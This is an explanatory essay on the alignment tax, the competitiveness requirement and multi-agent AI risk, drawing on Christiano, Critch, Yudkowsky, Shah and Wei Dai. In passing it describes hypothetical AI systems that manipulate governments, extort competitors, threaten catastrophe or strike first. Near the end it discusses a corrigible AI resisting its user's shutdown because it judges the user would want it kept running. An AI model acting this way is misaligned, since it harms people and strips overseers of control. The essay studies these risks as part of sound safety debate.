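# The competitiveness requirement and the alignment tax in a world of many AI developers

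## The charge of neglect and the reply to it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want them to do. Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes developers will build advanced AI by scaling existing machine-learning methods, without first discovering anything new about how intelligence works. The term comes from Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and later moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he described one such method, iterated amplification. A person supervises an AI in training with the help of several copies of that AI, so the supervisor grows more capable as the system does.

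Critics charge that alignment research of this kind overlooks the risks that arise among many developers and many AI systems. They object that it studies one person and one machine, while the future will hold many companies, governments and AI systems that affect one another. Defenders reply that prosaic alignment researchers have considered rival developers all along, because their central technical requirement, that safe methods be competitive with unsafe ones, would make little sense without rivals.

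### Counting the humans and the machines

Critch and Krueger (2020) gave the charge its best-known form in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which surveys 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They treat the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They sort the cases by the number of humans and the number of systems, always listing the humans first. In the table below, the share-trading case is theirs and the other examples are illustrations.

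| Kind of delegation | Who delegates to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One human stakeholder, one AI system | A person asks an assistant to plan a journey |
| Single/multi | One human stakeholder, several AI systems | A company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| Multi/single | Several human stakeholders, one AI system | Several governments share control of one forecasting system |
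| Multi/multi | Several human stakeholders, several AI systems | Competing firms trade shares through their own algorithms |

Critch and Krueger let an institution count as a "single human" if its members agree and organise well enough that an AI system could treat it as one person, though they leave open when that condition holds. They apply the term "AI system" to any collection of automated decision-making units, so a fleet of robots can count as many systems or as one. A company and its chatbot can therefore fall under single/single delegation even if thousands of people work at the company.

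Critch and Krueger judged that much of the technical research people cited as relevant to catastrophic risk from AI dealt mainly with the single/single case. They understood why, since an AI that caused human extinction would plainly have failed to do what humans wanted, and making a system do what even one person wants is still hard. But they argued that the single/single case would not last. Outsiders will want to own or share control of any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other research groups will want to reproduce the system once they see what it can do. Their multiplicity thesis is that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will be incentives for many stakeholders and many systems.

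On an optimistic view, multi/multi problems need no technical preparation, because people who have reliable single/single systems will coordinate their use by ordinary means, much as states signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying CFCs in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A precedent for the pessimistic view is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. Critch and Krueger defended the value judgement that it is wise to think through multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world needs the solutions, without choosing between these forecasts. Their 2020 charge is therefore a fairly mild one about preparation. Twelve of their 29 research directions fall under single/single delegation, and they expected discoveries there to carry over to the harder cases.

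Critch was blunter when writing alone in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He called progress in alignment "inadequate for ensuring existential safety" because it usually concerns one stakeholder and one system. He also scored ten research areas for their helpfulness to existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, which teaches systems what a person wants and belongs to the single/single case, got 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, the study of how algorithms can turn many people's wishes into group decisions, got 7.

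However, Critch's scores do not simply rise with the number of participants. He gave an 8 to interpretability, which makes a model's reasoning intelligible to people, though he classified it as single/single work. He gave a 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains many systems together, because he expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. Critch wanted research to help govern AI, and he valued interpretability partly because institutions can cooperate more easily when they understand one another's systems. Counting papers by the number of agents they involve would therefore be a poor measure of the neglect he had in mind.

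### Why prosaic alignment looks like the target

In 2018, Christiano defined an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when A is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared A to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants but may still misunderstand an instruction. The definition requires A to try, but not to succeed. Critch calls trying intent alignment and succeeding impact alignment, and Christiano also used the name intent alignment when he spoke to Filan. Single-single alignment is a plainer name for the same problem of making one AI system do what one human or one organisation wants.

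Christiano's definition of alignment involves one operator and one AI, with no competing developers. Because a definition only marks off a problem, this one is good evidence of which problem he chose to work on but weak evidence of what he assumed about the world around it. It would suggest that he had forgotten most of that world only if the definition were meant to describe it. He told 80,000 Hours that AI safety is broader than alignment and covers anything that might go badly with AI, as well as the technical and political work that could help.

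### What an aligned system costs

Those assumptions are clearer in the standard that a solution has to meet. A safe AI system is easy to build if it doesn't have to be useful, so researchers need a benchmark for judging aligned systems. The unaligned benchmark is the most capable system that developers could build if they ignored alignment. The competitiveness requirement is that an aligned system should cost only slightly more than that benchmark and perform almost as well.

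In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes between performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems do. Cost-competitiveness concerns how expensive the system is, and date-competitiveness concerns how soon it is ready. A system can fail on just one of these. For example, a model that matches its rivals in quality and price but arrives two years after them fails only on date.

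The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost, lost performance or delay of an aligned system compared with an unaligned alternative. In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research in the field, markovial and Dakara warn that the word "tax" can mislead, because the term covers developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. At one extreme, they write, there is no tax, so developers lose nothing by aligning a system and have no reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other, alignment takes away all of a system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between.

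A method meets the competitiveness requirement when its alignment tax is small, and how small it must be depends on who has to pay it. A tax of 10 per cent on running costs might be trivial to a laboratory without competitors but ruinous to one that competes on price.

markovial and Dakara credit Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to make the relevant actors willing to pay it, so that companies and governments bear the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align or by finding cheaper ways to align the rest. Christiano drew much the same line for 80,000 Hours. If the most effective AI differs from the AI that reliably does good, people must either coordinate to resist the pressure towards effectiveness or make enough technical progress to remove the trade-off.

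Willingness to accept the alignment tax is largely a matter for law, treaties and company policy, whereas prosaic alignment research works mainly on reducing the tax. The two approaches also help each other, because it is easier to persuade people to accept a smaller tax.

### The reply, step by step

The reply to the neglect charge rests on the competitiveness requirement, and it runs as follows.

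1. A lone developer with a secure lead could afford a safe system that was slow, expensive or weak.
2. Researchers in prosaic alignment demand methods that cost little beside the unaligned benchmark, because they believe developers will not be able to afford anything else.
3. They therefore assume developers without a secure lead, which is to say developers with rivals.

Christiano's remarks to 80,000 Hours support each step. He granted that an early developer of advanced AI could conceivably have a huge advantage, take its time and be picky about how it used its systems. He thought it much more likely that the first developers would be in a world already full of AI almost as good as theirs, with little time to spare. Such a world is multipolar, meaning that several actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest.

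When the interviewer asked how far an arms race was driving the lack of safety, Christiano answered that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". He thought "arms race" was too narrow a term for it. If property were perfectly secure, he said, a cautious person could keep some land and resources and go slowly, whatever everyone else did. In practice, those who make faster technological progress gain a larger share of resources, even without violence, so everyone is under pressure to keep up.

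He qualified this almost at once, saying that most people want to be richer next year and that many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical, even without competition. He guessed that removing competition might leave the problem "a third as large". This was a remark in conversation, not a measurement, but it weakens the strict form of the argument. A monopolist in a hurry would also balk at an expensive safe system, so a preference for cheap methods does not by itself show that a developer has rivals.

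The severity of the competitiveness requirement suggests that it is a response to rivalry. A monopolist who accepts a year's delay for safety loses only that year, but a company with close competitors may lose its position, and with it any influence over how others build AI. It is more accurate to reply that, on Christiano's account, rivalry is most of the reason for the requirement and impatience is the rest. This is one researcher's account, and others may have adopted the requirement for different reasons.

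### Many developers and many interacting systems

Even if the reply is sound, it shows only that researchers assumed many developers. The neglect charge also concerns interactions among many AI systems, and either condition can hold without the other. Two laboratories can race while each releases a single model that never interacts with the other's, and one company with no competitor can run thousands of AI agents that bargain with one another and copy one another's mistakes.

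Critch and Krueger list these dangers separately. In an unsafe development race, two teams both know about the alignment problem but still divert resources from safety to capability in order to win. A lower alignment tax weakens this incentive, because skimping on safety then frees fewer resources for capability.

Their category of uncoordinated development is different. In their example, Group A deploys a system that manages machine-learning development but lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm. Group A's system learns of it, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes too powerful for humanity to stop. Neither group is solely responsible for the result.

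They place another scenario in the same category. Idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient, and some of those corporations together come to sustain an economy that does not need humans. Because no one in particular deployed that economy, no one took charge of making it safe.

Single-single alignment with a low alignment tax might help even here, since a system that was really trying to do what Group A wanted might ask before it took on a dangerous new ability. But the main problem in both stories is that nobody is responsible for the combined effect, and the reply addresses only the alignment tax. Critch and Christiano went on to dispute, among other things, whether well-aligned systems would lead their owners to take that responsibility.

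### Motive, design constraint, object of study

Even where only developers are concerned, the question of whether alignment research "took rivalry into account" is too vague, because rivalry can play three different parts in research. It can be a motive for doing the work, a design constraint that the methods must satisfy, or an object of study. This report introduces the division, which comes from neither side of the dispute.

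Overcrowded hospitals, for example, might lead a chemist to look for a better antibiotic. The overcrowding might also require a drug that patients can take at home, which would rule out some promising compounds. In both cases, she would be studying antibiotics rather than hospital capacity.

Evidence that competition motivated research is easy to find, because researchers state their reasons in introductions and interviews. Christiano's remarks about competitive pressure are an example. Such statements are weak evidence that competition influenced the content of the research, because the paragraph about competition could often be deleted from a paper without changing its methods or results.

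To show that competitiveness constrains the design of alignment methods, one has to show that it affects which methods researchers choose. This happens when a researcher drops or alters a proposal because it would be too inefficient compared with the unaligned benchmark, or when an experimenter measures the performance lost to alignment and treats a large loss as a failure. But engineers in every field prefer efficient methods, so a concern with efficiency is evidence of competitive pressure only if the researcher compares the method with what a less careful competitor could build, or rejects a method that a developer without competitors would have been content to use.

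To study rivalry itself, researchers have to include it in their work as something that can vary. A theorist might change the number of developers in a model, or how far ahead the leader is, and work out how much risk each developer takes. An experimenter might let AI systems with different owners interact and record what happens.

The strength of the neglect charge depends on whether the evidence shows that rivalry was only a motive for the research, a constraint on its design, or its subject. If rivalry was only a motive, the critics are close to right, since the research would look the same had its authors never thought about competitors. If it was a design constraint, competition helped decide which methods exist, and the critics would have to narrow their complaint to the lack of research on competition and interaction themselves. Research that studied rivalry directly would answer even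 the narrower complaint, but only for the kind of rivalry it examined. A model of competing laboratories, for example, does not show how their AI systems would treat one another.

The critics and the defenders can also both be right about the same piece of work. For example, researchers might choose a method for training one assistant to serve one user over a safer alternative because the alternative would make its developer less competitive. Competition determined their choice, but the method still falls under single/single delegation in Critch and Krueger's scheme.

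## Christiano's argument from competition between developers

Christiano explained his reasoning about costly safety methods in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. He calls technical progress the technical solution to the problem of controlling AI, and coordination the social solution. He thinks the world needs some of each, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, so how good the technical solution has to be depends on how well people can coordinate.

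### Efficiency and safety as ratios

Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system people could build with the available technology. He measures efficiency by comparing a system's cost with that of the most efficient system that can do the same task. A safe system that costs twice as much as the best alternative is thus 50 per cent efficient, and its alignment tax is the shortfall from 100 per cent.

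A safe system acts as its users would want and leaves them in control of most of the money or influence it acquires. Christiano measures safety by the fraction of the system's output that the user can expect to capture, with the rest going to ends the user did not choose. Many futurists expect systems to be either almost perfectly safe or not safe at all. If they are right, an intermediate score can represent uncertainty, so a system with an even chance of either scores 50 per cent.

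In Christiano's simple model, a system's output is proportional to its efficiency, and its safety determines how much of that output the user keeps. To take invented numbers, suppose the most efficient system produces 100 units and diverts 20 of them to its own ends, while a perfectly safe system is half as efficient and produces 50. A user who wants the highest return will choose the unsafe system and keep 80 units. If researchers make the safe system 90 per cent as efficient, the same user will choose it and keep 90 units, without any law or appeal to conscience.

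Christiano expects some people to use unsafe systems even when safe ones would earn them more. Some will share an unsafe system's values or value the spread of intelligence for its own sake, and others will take subsidies from people who do. An efficient safe system would not stop these users, but it would keep their resources from growing faster than everyone else's. He therefore claims that systems both efficient and safe would address the most serious concerns, however badly society coordinates.

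Christiano's definition of efficiency excludes some safety methods. As AI becomes cheaper relative to human labour, human involvement becomes a larger disadvantage, so he concludes that efficient systems must eventually need almost no human labour. A method that relied on a person to approve every important decision would not meet this requirement, however safe it was.

### How an advantage compounds

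If unsafe systems are more efficient than safe ones, resources invested in them compound faster, and humanity's share of influence gradually shrinks. Christiano estimates on Arbital that, in the current world, a tenfold boost to productivity would multiply the proportional influence of unsafe investment by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. The figure depends on whether one compares the boost with average economic growth or with the return on other capital investments.

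He does not state the growth rates behind this range, but 3.5 and 7 per cent a year come close to reproducing it. A quantity that grows continuously at a rate *g* for *t* years multiplies by e^(*gt*), where e is about 2.718. Ten times 3.5 per cent is 35 per cent a year, which over ten years multiplies the quantity by e^3.5, or about 33. Ten times 7 per cent is 70 per cent a year, which over the same period multiplies it by e^7, or about 1,100.

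Those factors leave out the growth of everyone else's resources. Dividing by that growth lowers the relative gain to a factor of about 23 in the slower case and 545 in the faster one. With an advantage of 10 per cent, growth of 3.5 per cent becomes 3.85 per cent, growth of 7 per cent becomes 7.7 per cent, and the relative gain over the decade is only about 4 to 7 per cent.

The table extends the calculation to a case in which people invest 0.1% of the world's resources unsafely, and shows how long that share would take to grow to half of the total.

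| Growth of safe investment | Advantage of unsafe systems | Relative influence after ten years | Time to grow from 0.1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | 10% | 1.04 times | About 2,000 years |
| 3.5% a year | Tenfold | 23 times | About 22 years |
| 7% a year | 10% | 1.07 times | About 1,000 years |
| 7% a year | Tenfold | 545 times | About 11 years |

These figures depend on several assumptions. Owners of unsafe systems must reinvest everything they earn and keep finding equally profitable investments as their holdings grow. Governments must not tax, ban or seize the systems, and Christiano says that a strong social response could thwart the economic process. The calculation also leaves out theft and war, treating productivity as the only way to gain influence. It assumes that safe systems can compete with unsafe ones that are equally productive, a premise close to what Christiano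 later called the strategy-stealing assumption.

The result also depends on the growth rates, which are those of an economy without advanced AI. If AI raised ordinary growth to 30 per cent a year, a 10 per cent advantage would be worth three percentage points, and the relative gain over a decade would be about 35 per cent. A small gap is therefore harmless only while growth is slow or society keeps correcting for it. Christiano warned readers not to become too attached to conclusions that depend heavily on the model. Most changes to the numbers would alter the dates in the table, but a tenfold gap would still have a much larger effect than a small one.

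### Turning the gap into a research target

Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10 per cent gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but is "pretty unlikely" to handle a tenfold gap. He gives reasons for both judgements but has no data to support them.

For small gaps, he expects informal coordination to make up much of the difference. Engineers generally prefer projects they see as good for humanity, which slightly hinders unsafe projects and slightly improves the best safe systems. Regulation could also offset a modest gap without a treaty, since it would only have to make unsafe projects a little more difficult. But he would be surprised if international agreements held back systems many times more efficient than the safe alternatives, and he compares that task to nuclear disarmament.

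A large gap also makes coordination harder, because people have less time to reach an agreement, they gain more by breaking it, and it takes fewer cheats to ruin it. With a tenfold gap and the growth rates above, regulators who missed 0.1% of all investment would face a crisis within a generation.

Christiano's Arbital essay derives a target for research from this. A technical improvement is valuable roughly to the extent that it raises the chance that social measures can cover the remaining gap. Raising the efficiency of safe systems from 1 to 10 per cent is a tenfold improvement, but it achieves little if society would probably fail at either level. Raising it from 10 to 90 per cent is a ninefold improvement, and it shrinks the gap from one that society probably cannot handle to one that it probably can. Gains beyond 90 per cent matter less because social measures have a good chance of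 covering the rest.

Christiano prefers technical work to campaigning partly because he thinks it takes fewer resources to make a difference there. He told 80,000 Hours that people's behaviour, including how much they invest in safety and how well they reach agreements, causes more of the uncertainty about the outcome than advance technical research does. But he thought that increasing that research by 10 per cent would take very few resources, whereas an equally large change in behaviour would be "a kind of epic project".

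### The case for prosaic alignment

Christiano used similar reasoning in the argument for prosaic alignment he published in November 2016. He estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that developers would build generally capable AI without new ideas about intelligence. He argued that researchers could start working on that case immediately because they already knew roughly what the methods would be.

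Christiano's example was a company run by a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, in this case profit. The company might sell goods for less than any human firm, but it might also manipulate governments and extort money from competitors. Shareholders would benefit only while they kept control of its hardware and reward, and law enforcement could restrain it only while it remained fairly weak.

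People could respond by agreeing to use only systems with enough built-in limits to remain under control. Christiano worried that anyone could gain an economic advantage by not fully complying with the agreement, so even a few defectors might rapidly overtake an honest majority. He thought humanity could probably handle this situation, but he saw a significant risk of disaster, which he expected to be greater if AI development was fragmented.

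In this argument, rivalry gives researchers a reason to look for better methods but does not determine what those methods should be like. Christiano specified the methods in February 2017.

### Secure, competitive and scalable methods

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), Christiano asked for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method works even in the least convenient circumstances, including when an adversary chooses the AI's inputs. He accepted that no system performs well on every input, but hoped for systems that never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people.

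A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning system becomes much more powerful. Requiring scalability probably rules out any method that depends on a hand-written reward function, since a function that only approximates what people want is likely to fail once the system is sophisticated enough.

Under the competitiveness requirement, alignment would ideally cause no loss of efficiency or capability. Developers would not need extra engineering for each new field, or much more data or computation, and they could still use whatever techniques worked best.

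Christiano added a more precise criterion: the extra costs of alignment should be sublinear. Let *R* be the resources that go into an AI system, and *C*(*R*) the part that goes to alignment research and to the added expense of running an aligned system. *C*(*R*)/*R* should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. A developer who spends 10 units out of 100 on alignment, and later 100 out of 10,000, is on course to meet the criterion, because the share has fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A method that always takes 10 per cent would fail, even though Christiano thought that society had a good chance of coping with a 10 per cent gap. One possible reason for the stricter standard is that the effects of a gap compound, so a fixed percentage gap does more damage each year if powerful AI speeds up growth.

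He gave two reasons for demanding competitiveness, and only one of them involves rivals.

His argument from honesty is that researchers can easily tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but find it very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive method will fall short. A safety method that forbids a certain technique, for example, is clearly not competitive in general, but nobody knows how much the ban will disadvantage developers until they know how important the technique becomes. Researchers who accept some unspecified loss can too easily persuade themselves that it will be small. A method that works with every technique they can foresee is also more likely to work with unforeseen ones.

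His argument from coordination is that nobody can use an uncompetitive method unless others do too. If controlling AI systems makes them less efficient, whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe will by default build the most efficient systems. Governments might prevent this with regulation, but Christiano thought such rules would be hard to enforce within one country and harder still between countries, because a state that held back its own AI industry could fall behind a less prudent one. He expected alignment to require some sacrifice from society, and wanted researchers to keep that sacrifice small so that coordination would be as easy as possible.

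The argument from honesty would hold even with only one developer. It justifies a strict limit on the alignment tax, but it does not explain why the tax matters so much. A patient developer without rivals could accept a method whose tax was unknown and possibly very large. Anyone who relies on the argument from honesty therefore also needs a reason to care about the tax, which the argument from coordination provides.

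Christiano's post raises two objections to giving up on AI that exceeds human ability. The first is that people would lose huge benefits, which would be true even with a single developer. The second is that the restraint would last only as long as everyone with access to AI cooperated in holding their systems back. He gave 80,000 Hours the same two motives, wanting the benefits and fearing a competitor.

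Christiano also uses competition to argue for scalability. If a method stops working as AI improves, developers have to keep repairing it, and the work of repairing it may again leave them with a hard choice between alignment and capability.

Christiano thought most research programmes were very unlikely to meet all three standards, and said this was why his lists of promising approaches were so short. He used the standards to choose what to work on, which is better evidence of a design constraint than a remark about arms races would be. But he applied all three together, so the short lists do not show how many approaches competitiveness alone ruled out.

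### Whether the standard is too strict

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected to these standards in a comment after the Alignment Forum republished *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* in January 2019. He thought they were very difficult to satisfy and perhaps unnecessary for a good outcome. As he understood it, Christiano's strategy was to aim for something known to be sufficient and weaken the requirements only if researchers found a fundamental obstacle. Shah worried that they might never find the obstacle even if it existed. They could spend years looking for a method that guarantees robustness, even though the systems people actually trained would have been robust enough never to fail catastrophically.

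Christiano had already answered in the post that it is very hard to say in advance what is possible, and that until he saw a fundamental obstruction he would assign a significant probability to success, perhaps after slightly weakening the goals. If there was an obstruction, he wanted researchers to understand it in detail, because that would improve later research and help people build institutions to cope with the limits of alignment.

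This answer does not fully meet the objection, because Christiano's second argument works only if researchers can recognise that a goal is impossible, which Shah doubted. Shah traced this doubt to his pessimism about finding such obstacles through conceptual reasoning, but said he was less confident in his position when he put it that way, since conceptual reasoning had sometimes been very important.

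Shah's example concerned security, however, and the case for relaxing competitiveness is different. Researchers can measure a loss of efficiency more easily than they can rule out a rare catastrophe, and Christiano's Arbital essay already tolerates a small one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith openly relaxes the standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* By his definition, a solution does not have to let its users keep up with extremely incautious actors. A looser definition relies more on coordination, so people's choice of standard depends partly on how much they trust governments and companies to restrain incautious actors.

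### What happens when the rivals are far behind

Christiano's reasons for demanding competitive methods are mixed, so it would help to know what he would demand if developers had no rivals. He considers almost exactly that case in a postscript to the Arbital essay headed "Foom", slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. He imagines AI going from something nobody cares about to radically superhuman in days or weeks, while the rest of the world carries on at its usual pace. The first developers might then take over the world before anyone else caught up.

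He writes that a runaway lead of this kind "generally lowers the bar for technical solutions". A safe system that was ten times less efficient might be acceptable, even if its developers then needed ten weeks to take over instead of one. The delay would matter only if competitors were close behind. Anyone who expects such a leap should therefore care more about raising safe systems from 0.001 to 10 per cent efficiency, since 10 per cent may be enough.

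The strongest evidence in Christiano's writing that competition shaped the requirement is that his target changes with how far behind the rivals are, while his framework, definitions and tenfold penalty stay the same. A safe system at 10 per cent efficiency may be good enough if rivals are far behind, but society probably cannot protect it if they are close. If he had wanted efficiency only for the sake of good engineering, the distance of the rivals would have made no difference.

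Christiano's list of social solutions includes a slower version of the same case, in which a single safety-conscious project develops most AI and has a large enough lead to use safe but inefficient systems. The project would have to keep its lead indefinitely, or until someone found a way to make AI both safe and efficient. The reply to the neglect charge starts from this case of a lone developer with a secure lead. Christiano did not recommend the arrangement. He thought a leap within weeks was unlikely, and he was somewhat sceptical that an early project could or should take over the world.

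The postscript is less helpful for separating the effects of rivalry from those of impatience. Christiano says that a lone developer might accept waiting ten weeks instead of one, but hardly anyone would mind that delay. He does not discuss a tenfold penalty that turned three years into thirty, which would be much harder for a monopolist to accept. The postscript therefore supports the claim that close rivals make the requirement stricter, but it leaves open how strict the requirement would be for a developer who had no close rivals but was in a hurry.

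### The tax as a delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the burden of alignment in terms of development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), also published on Arbital, he compared two projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The first is responsible, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. The second takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Both have the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing power.

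Yudkowsky claims that the responsible project will normally take at least 50 per cent longer than the careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. The responsible project would then normally need at least three years if the careless one needs two, and at least twelve if the careless one needs ten.

Yudkowsky supports the estimate mainly with analogies from engineering. Space probes need unusual amounts of testing because nobody can repair them after launch. NASA has produced almost error-free code for some projects, which he says cost 100 times as much per line as usual. For AI, he expects developers to build additional parts for monitoring the system and to forgo techniques they cannot inspect. They would also have to stop work whenever something unexplained happened, and having people review the system's major decisions would limit how fast it could run. These comparisons make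 a delay plausible but do not establish its size, and Yudkowsky chose cases in which failure has unusually serious consequences.

Unlike Christiano, Yudkowsky presents the delay as a normal consequence of doing the job carefully, whatever safety plan a project adopts. He expects a careful project to take on the extra work of human review, whereas Christiano's definition of efficiency rules out relying on it in the long run. If the delay is unavoidable, a careful project needs a lead at least that long over its rivals, but a shorter lead may be enough if researchers can reduce the delay. Rivalry affects both writers' conclusions, but only Christiano makes competitiveness a requirement for an alignment method.

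He also recognised that the two approaches can be combined. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked about the interview with 80,000 Hours, wanting to know how a plan to build aligned AI accounted for competition, since a manufacturer of very safe cars achieves little if few people buy them. Christiano replied that customers care somewhat about safety, that legislators may regulate, and that a few leading developers might all make the investment if it were cheap enough. He wrote that if those leaders are willing to invest in safety, the world might survive a loss of competitiveness "in line with the size of their lead", though he added that the real situation was messier.

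Suppose a careless project would need three years and the careful leader is six months ahead. The leader can then use a method that adds about 17 per cent to its development time without falling behind, but not one that adds Yudkowsky's 50 per cent. For that, it would need a lead of eighteen months or an agreement with its rivals to wait. Whether a leader would actually use its lead for safety is a separate question, which economists and other theorists have studied with game-theoretic models of AI races.

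## The dispute over whether cheap alignment is enough

Even if researchers made aligned AI systems almost as cheap and capable as unaligned ones, the owners of the aligned systems would still have competitors, some of them with unaligned systems, and might lose control of the future anyway. Christiano took up this problem in a 2019 essay, which contains his most explicit reasoning about a world with unaligned competitors. Competition among AI systems is the essay's subject as well as his reason for wanting efficient methods. Two years later he argued about the problem with Critch, who thought that AI systems could serve their owners fairly well and still cause human extinction by competing with one another.

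### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano imagines that humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. He asks whether at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then go, on average, to things humans like.

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued that they would. She divided the humans into 99 groups with 1 per cent of the resources each, equal to the AI's share. If every human group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each group, including the AI, should expect a hundredth of the eventual influence, so the humans together should expect 99 per cent.

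The symmetry depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it. For example, money is more flexible than a factory that can only make paperclips. Humans need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI with a simple, fixed goal can pursue it immediately.

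The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. Christiano expects an aligned AI to find good strategies the same way an unaligned AI would, so nobody has to watch the unaligned AI and copy its moves. The aligned AI could, for instance, run the same business and pay the profits into a different bank account.

Some strategies only work for people with particular values. For example, a group might gain influence by working mainly with people who share its aims. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the reverse, because a minority has fewer potential allies. This favours humans as long as they hold most of the resources and want broadly similar things.

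If aligning an AI makes it less competitive, the symmetry no longer holds, because the humans' systems will be worse than the unaligned AI at finding and carrying out strategies. Christiano lists this first among eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers it the most important. He also uses the assumption to lower the standard for alignment research. Researchers can build an AI without knowing what humanity ultimately wants, as long as it preserves people's share of influence while they work that out.

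Rohin Shah was unsure how the world would arrive at Christiano's starting point. He usually worried that developers would fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and he expected that AI to end up with most of the resources. He could imagine a 99 to 1 split if developers had mostly solved alignment but someone still created unaligned systems by accident or out of malice. Christiano's assumption therefore applies only after researchers have found a way to align AI with little loss of competitiveness, and it is not a reason to think that they will.

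### Advantages that cheap alignment would not remove

Several of Christiano's other ten failures would remain even if aligned systems cost nothing extra. One is that humans are fragile. An AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that people depend on, and people might have no equally effective threat. Christiano notes that machines could also be the more vulnerable side, since they rely on complicated infrastructure.

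Persuasion creates a similar weakness. If an aligned AI does whatever a particular person wants, a rival can redirect it by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but they might find this too great a sacrifice. It may also be easier to convert people to a simple ideology than to complex and subtle values, in which case followers of the simple ideology could gain influence through persuasion in a way that others could not match.

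Bargaining can also favour a minority. Christiano imagined a case in which 99 per cent of agents have one set of values, 1 per cent have another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't make the same threat if it cares about the world's survival. He had no strong view on how serious this problem is. He was less worried about reckless agents who use productive but dangerous technologies, because he thought it much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident.

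Unaligned systems might also cooperate more easily. If their goals are simple and explicit, they can agree on a compromise and pursue it together. Humans who want flexible influence must decide who will govern what they jointly produce. Christiano thought people already had reasonably good ways to decide this.

Finally, people care about things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose the AI has 1 per cent of all resources and invests all of it in gaining such influence, while humans have the other 99 per cent and invest only a tenth of it. The AI might then end up with about 9 per cent of the influence (1 part in 10.9) instead of 1 per cent. Christiano, who rounds this to 10 per cent, thinks the AI would probably gain this advantage only once, and that the majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

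Christiano concluded that the assumption is not really true, but is close enough that people can reason as if it were and then examine how it might fail. His judgement covered eleven separate problems, most of which he discussed without numbers. A later reviewer of the essay found the list of failures more convincing than the conclusion, and expected unaligned systems to have more influence than their resources would suggest, even in nearly ideal conditions.

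Another reader objected that an AI could simply strike first. With current technology, this reader thought, a group with even 0.25 per cent of the world's resources would have a high chance of defeating everyone else. Copying its strategy after the attack would be no use. Christiano's assumption requires only that humans had an equally good option before the attack, but they could hardly use that option if they didn't know the AI existed. In this case, secrecy and the advantage of attacking would matter more than the alignment tax.

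### Whether a corrigible system can compete

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, doubted that aligned systems could match unaligned ones at long-term planning. His objection concerned corrigible systems, which people can correct or shut down. Christiano hoped to build such systems to serve a user's short-term preferences, including the preference to remain in control.

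Dai pointed out that users make mistakes, and that a corrigible AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than an AI that pursues a long-term goal with superhuman skill, particularly if unaligned systems exploit them. The user may also fail to see the value of a resource, such as a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may know that the opponent is gaining better positions but have no way to respond except to hand every decision to another AI that plays to win.

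Christiano replied that he had a broader instruction in mind. The user would tell the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than to start a car company. The AI could then use everything an unaligned system would know about which resources are useful. He defined a user's preferences as what the user would want after careful reflection, which might differ from what the user would say on the spot.

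Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano had elsewhere described systems that followed much narrower preferences, such as a wish to schedule an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences when arguing that the systems would be safe, and on broad ones when arguing that they would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only a step in training, and that the system developers deployed would learn from an even more capable overseer, as in iterated amplification.

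This answer explains how a corrigible system might plan well, but it also makes the system's safety depend on how well it predicts what its user would want on reflection. Dai gave the example of an AI that concludes its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. The AI might then resist the user's attempt to switch it off, which corrigibility was originally supposed to prevent. Christiano said people might want to require systems to accept correction in every case, even when a system judged that its user would not want this on reflection.

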